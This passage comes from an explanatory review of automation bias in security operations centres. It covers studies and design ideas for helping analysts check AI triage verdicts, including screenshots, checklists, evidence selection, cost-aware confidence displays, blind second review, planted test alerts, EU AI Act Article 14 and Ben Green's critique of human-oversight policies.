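The highlighted path measurably reduced over-reliance on large mazes, which took real effort to solve, but not on small and medium ones. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation, because following it took almost as much work as solving the maze. In an exploratory test, 15 people saw everything after the illegal wall crossing in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

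People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus, but only the most accurate tenth of participants received it, so a careful worker could easily earn nothing. A SOC that measures analysts by closed tickets discourages checking, which takes time and brings them no credit.

A triage agent's wrong explanations may lack the kind of visible flaw that every wrong explanation in the mazes contained. In Bono's trial, no planted explanation obviously contradicted its email, so reading one closely would have revealed little. Making explanations easy to check helps when they point to evidence the analyst can inspect, such as a log entry.

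Banstola and colleagues made a change of this kind at the University of South Florida. Their agent first reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to use it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had a separate browser capture a picture of each source page, which the language model could not invent the way it could invent a sentence about an address's reputation.

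Before the change, analysts had used the agent on only three tickets in more than four weeks. In the following two months, they used it on 105 and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those reports. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the filed report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%. Banstola and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because only three tickets came before the change. Analysts were also becoming more familiar with the tool.

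Higher adoption doesn't show better judgement, because screenshots make a report easier to check but also easier to file unread, and either effect would raise the similarity score. A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. When the agent mistook a background link for evidence of malware, it looked up that malware on VirusTotal, a file-reputation service. A screenshot of the result would have been authentic but irrelevant to the computer in question. Nobody has tested whether the screenshots helped analysts catch more of the agent's errors.

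### A set procedure for junior analysts

Analysts can also dismiss an alert too early because it looks familiar, even without an AI verdict. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at a commercial SOC that works with Eindhoven University of Technology. Five interns with about three months' experience thought aloud as they judged 200 alerts, with two interns judging each one. Ten simulated attacks produced 22 of the alerts.

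The researchers compared the interns' work with a four-step procedure:

1. Does the detection rule concern something relevant to this customer?
2. What other alerts surround this one, and how often has it fired before?
3. What was the internal machine doing?
4. What evidence is there of an attack, and of its success?

Interns examined the internal machine in 97% of investigations but covered each of the other steps in only about half. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, they gave a "404" (page not found) response as a direct reason for dismissal. This reasoning is often sound, because malware can't arrive from a page that no longer exists. But an analyst who starts by looking for a quick reason to dismiss an alert will miss anything that check doesn't cover.

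Kersten and colleagues then added a panel to the SOC's software, with a tab for each step, ready-made searches and checkboxes. It reminded analysts of the procedure without forcing them to follow it. About a year later, four other interns used the panel in 36 investigations, covering 18 of the original alerts. They checked the rule's relevance every time and looked at related alerts in 89% of cases. They also needed significantly fewer actions on the attack alerts. The panel did not reduce the number of actions on harmless alerts, where some interns kept searching after they had enough evidence to stop.

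This test used real triage but was small. It compared different people a year apart, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the groups. The researchers counted spoken actions rather than minutes, and the main text doesn't compare the groups' accuracy. In their earlier evaluation of the procedure, following it raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, which would take an analyst from 80% correct to about 91%. Neither experiment included an AI verdict. A checklist might stop an analyst from accepting a verdict too quickly, or the agent might fill in all four items and leave the analyst only to approve them.

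### Choosing the context for the analyst

Another approach has the machine select the evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. *ContextBuddy*, a system from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, learns from past investigations which kinds of data helped with which alerts. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had no records from real analysts, so they trained it on simulated ones. They then tested it with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system.

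Each person classified four alerts with all the data, four with only the data ContextBuddy had selected, and four with a ContextBuddy selection they could change. They saw how each piece of data counted for or against each type of attack, but no recommended answer.

| | All data | Selected data | Selection they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
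| Right on the "false positive" alert, of 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

ContextBuddy's selection saved 45 seconds an alert and raised accuracy by 21 points, from 34 to 45 correct answers out of 52. But seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of difficult alert, and each person saw only one alert of that kind per condition. The gain disappeared when people could change the selection. That condition always came last, so fatigue may be the cause. Singh and colleagues suggest that an expert might use the extra data better.

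The best result came when participants couldn't see what the machine had left out. They were still relying on the machine's selection, which would mislead anyone who depended on it if it omitted the decisive log. The study didn't test bad selections.

Leaving out the recommendation may change which errors people make even if overall accuracy stays about the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared a system that recommends an answer with one that presents evidence on competing hypotheses. Accuracy was similar overall, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a conclusion, and expertise did not prevent this. A SOC could miss this effect if it compared the two designs only on accuracy.

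### Confidence displays and unequal costs

A screen might show that an alert is "15% likely to be malicious". Many analysts would probably read that as "safe", but if a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, escalating is the better choice above

1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that accounts for these costs. It would show a probability corrected to match how often such alerts turn out to be attacks, a warning when the model's prediction is uncertain, and a recommendation based on the 9% threshold. The display would take no longer to read than an ordinary score, but analysts would have more escalations to handle.

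They tested the idea on a public dataset of network traffic with two detection models. They simulated analysts with rules that escalated every alert above a fixed score. One rule represented a plain screen, another an analyst who trusts raw confidence scores too much, and the last the proposed display. In the cost column, each missed attack counts as ten and each false alarm as one.

| Model | Escalates above | Attacks missed | False alarms | Cost |
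|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | 9%, corrected | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | 9%, corrected | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

No person looked at any display, so the simulation only compares thresholds. The lower threshold missed fewer attacks and raised more false alarms, as any lower threshold would. The uncertainty warning escalates alerts scored between 45% and 55% even if they fall below the threshold, but it had no effect on the result because all of those alerts were already above the 9% threshold.

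The dataset also makes frequent escalation look better than it would in a typical SOC, because its standard test set has more attacks (45,332) than harmless records (37,000). If Chowdhury and Tanvir used the whole test set, escalating every alert would have given a total of 37,000 on their cost measure, lower than the proposed rule's total with logistic regression. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, escalating everything would be impossible.

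It is still unknown whether the display would change analysts' behaviour. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would each use all three screens. A good test would include some high-confidence scores that are wrong, since a recommendation backed by a cost calculation could be especially persuasive.

### An independent second review

A second analyst can catch what the first one missed if the second doesn't start from the same verdict. When analysts in Microsoft's trial saw the agent's verdict, they missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly dismissed, compared with 17% when they didn't see it. If two analysts reviewed each such email and the team escalated it when either objected, the team would miss only the emails that both analysts missed.

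| Second analyst | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if errors overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the verdict | 21% | 46% |
| Doesn't see the verdict | 8% | 17% |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns, since an email that fools one person tends to fool another. Even if errors overlap completely, a second analyst who can't see the verdict does better than two who can see it and make independent errors.

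But this arrangement produces many false alarms. Unaided analysts called 35% of the correctly dismissed emails malicious, so a team that escalated on any objection would send on at least that share of its harmless mail. The second review also roughly doubles the work. A SOC could reserve it for alerts about its most important machines and accounts, where a miss would do the most harm. These figures are only a calculation from Bono's results, because the trial had no second reviewers.

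### Planted test items

A planted test item is an alert with a known correct answer that the team places in the ordinary queue without telling the reviewer. These items measure whether reviewers catch errors, and the team can tell reviewers about a missed attack within minutes, which seldom happens in real work. Kersten and colleagues made their test items by replaying recorded attack traffic into the SOC's sensors, after changing the times and target addresses to fit the networks the SOC monitors. To test reliance on an agent, a team would also have to attach a wrong "benign" verdict to the alert.

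Suppose 12 analysts each open 100 alerts a day, and one of each analyst's alerts is a planted attack with a wrong verdict. Reviewing the planted attacks takes 1% of their time. Within nine working days, the team has more than 100 results, enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often the group accepts wrong verdicts. Estimating one analyst's rate as precisely would take 100 working days. The planted attacks would also raise the share of attacks among opened alerts from 2.25% to about 3.2%, which might make analysts slightly less reluctant to report one.

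For years, airports have used software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. But a screener's score on these images doesn't show how many real weapons get through, because real ones may be better hidden.

Laboratory evidence on a related method is more useful. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) had volunteers search simulated luggage for weapons. Short periods with frequent weapons and feedback reduced misses in later periods, when weapons were rare and there was no feedback. The short periods mainly made people more willing to report a weapon, so false alarms also rose. Epping and colleagues' field experiment with planted items provides similar evidence for medical images. These studies don't show that planted alerts would make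 security analysts less likely to follow a wrong verdict.

If the planted alerts are easier to catch than the agent's natural mistakes, analysts can score well on the test and still miss real attacks. The team must also keep planted alerts from locking real accounts, and keep them out of the training data unless it labels them as tests.

### Whether awareness is enough

Teaching analysts about automation bias takes an hour and adds no work per alert, but it is among the weaker remedies. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about court psychiatrists and psychologists, and recommends controlling what experts see and in what order. It bases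 this on existing research rather than a new experiment.

Carton and colleagues told all their participants that the toxicity model was "not entirely reliable", but its predictions still raised agreement by ten points. The warning was not enough to prevent this increase, but it may have reduced it. There was no unwarned group to compare against.

An analyst who takes a general warning about errors seriously but has no quick way to check which verdicts are wrong can only become more suspicious of all of them, including the correct ones. Information about specific weaknesses helps more, for instance that the agent can't inspect encrypted traffic or often misreads background links.

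### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

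Most systems that triage security alerts or posts fall outside this rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not content moderation. Under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of infrastructure. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might still count as high-risk, because the list covers monitoring workers.

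Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article's strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other high-risk systems, the law lets the provider and the user decide the form of oversight. A provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, although the duty to make oversight effective should require more.

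### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can spot an algorithm's errors, while most evidence suggests people do this badly. The policies then give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it. When the system fails, the blame falls on that person rather than on whoever bought or built it.

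One reply to the claim that oversight is useless is that people do catch some errors. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly dismissed, and all of those would have gone through without them. But a manager who approves an agent on the assumption that analysts will catch nearly all its mistakes is still falsely reassured.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and wants institutions designed to compensate, with collective decisions and outside scrutiny. A blind second review or a planted test guards against the same weaknesses on a small scale. One could also argue that weak oversight may be better than none, because organisations will use these systems whether or not the law requires human oversight.

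Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the task and that its planned form of oversight works, with evidence from experiments, and then get public approval, rather than simply drop the human. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions can take away people's liberty or benefits. The public approval step doesn't apply to a private SOC, and an analyst can undo many of its actions in minutes. But a SOC could apply the first half of the test before it buys an agent, by giving its own analysts a few dozen wrong verdicts mixed in with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.
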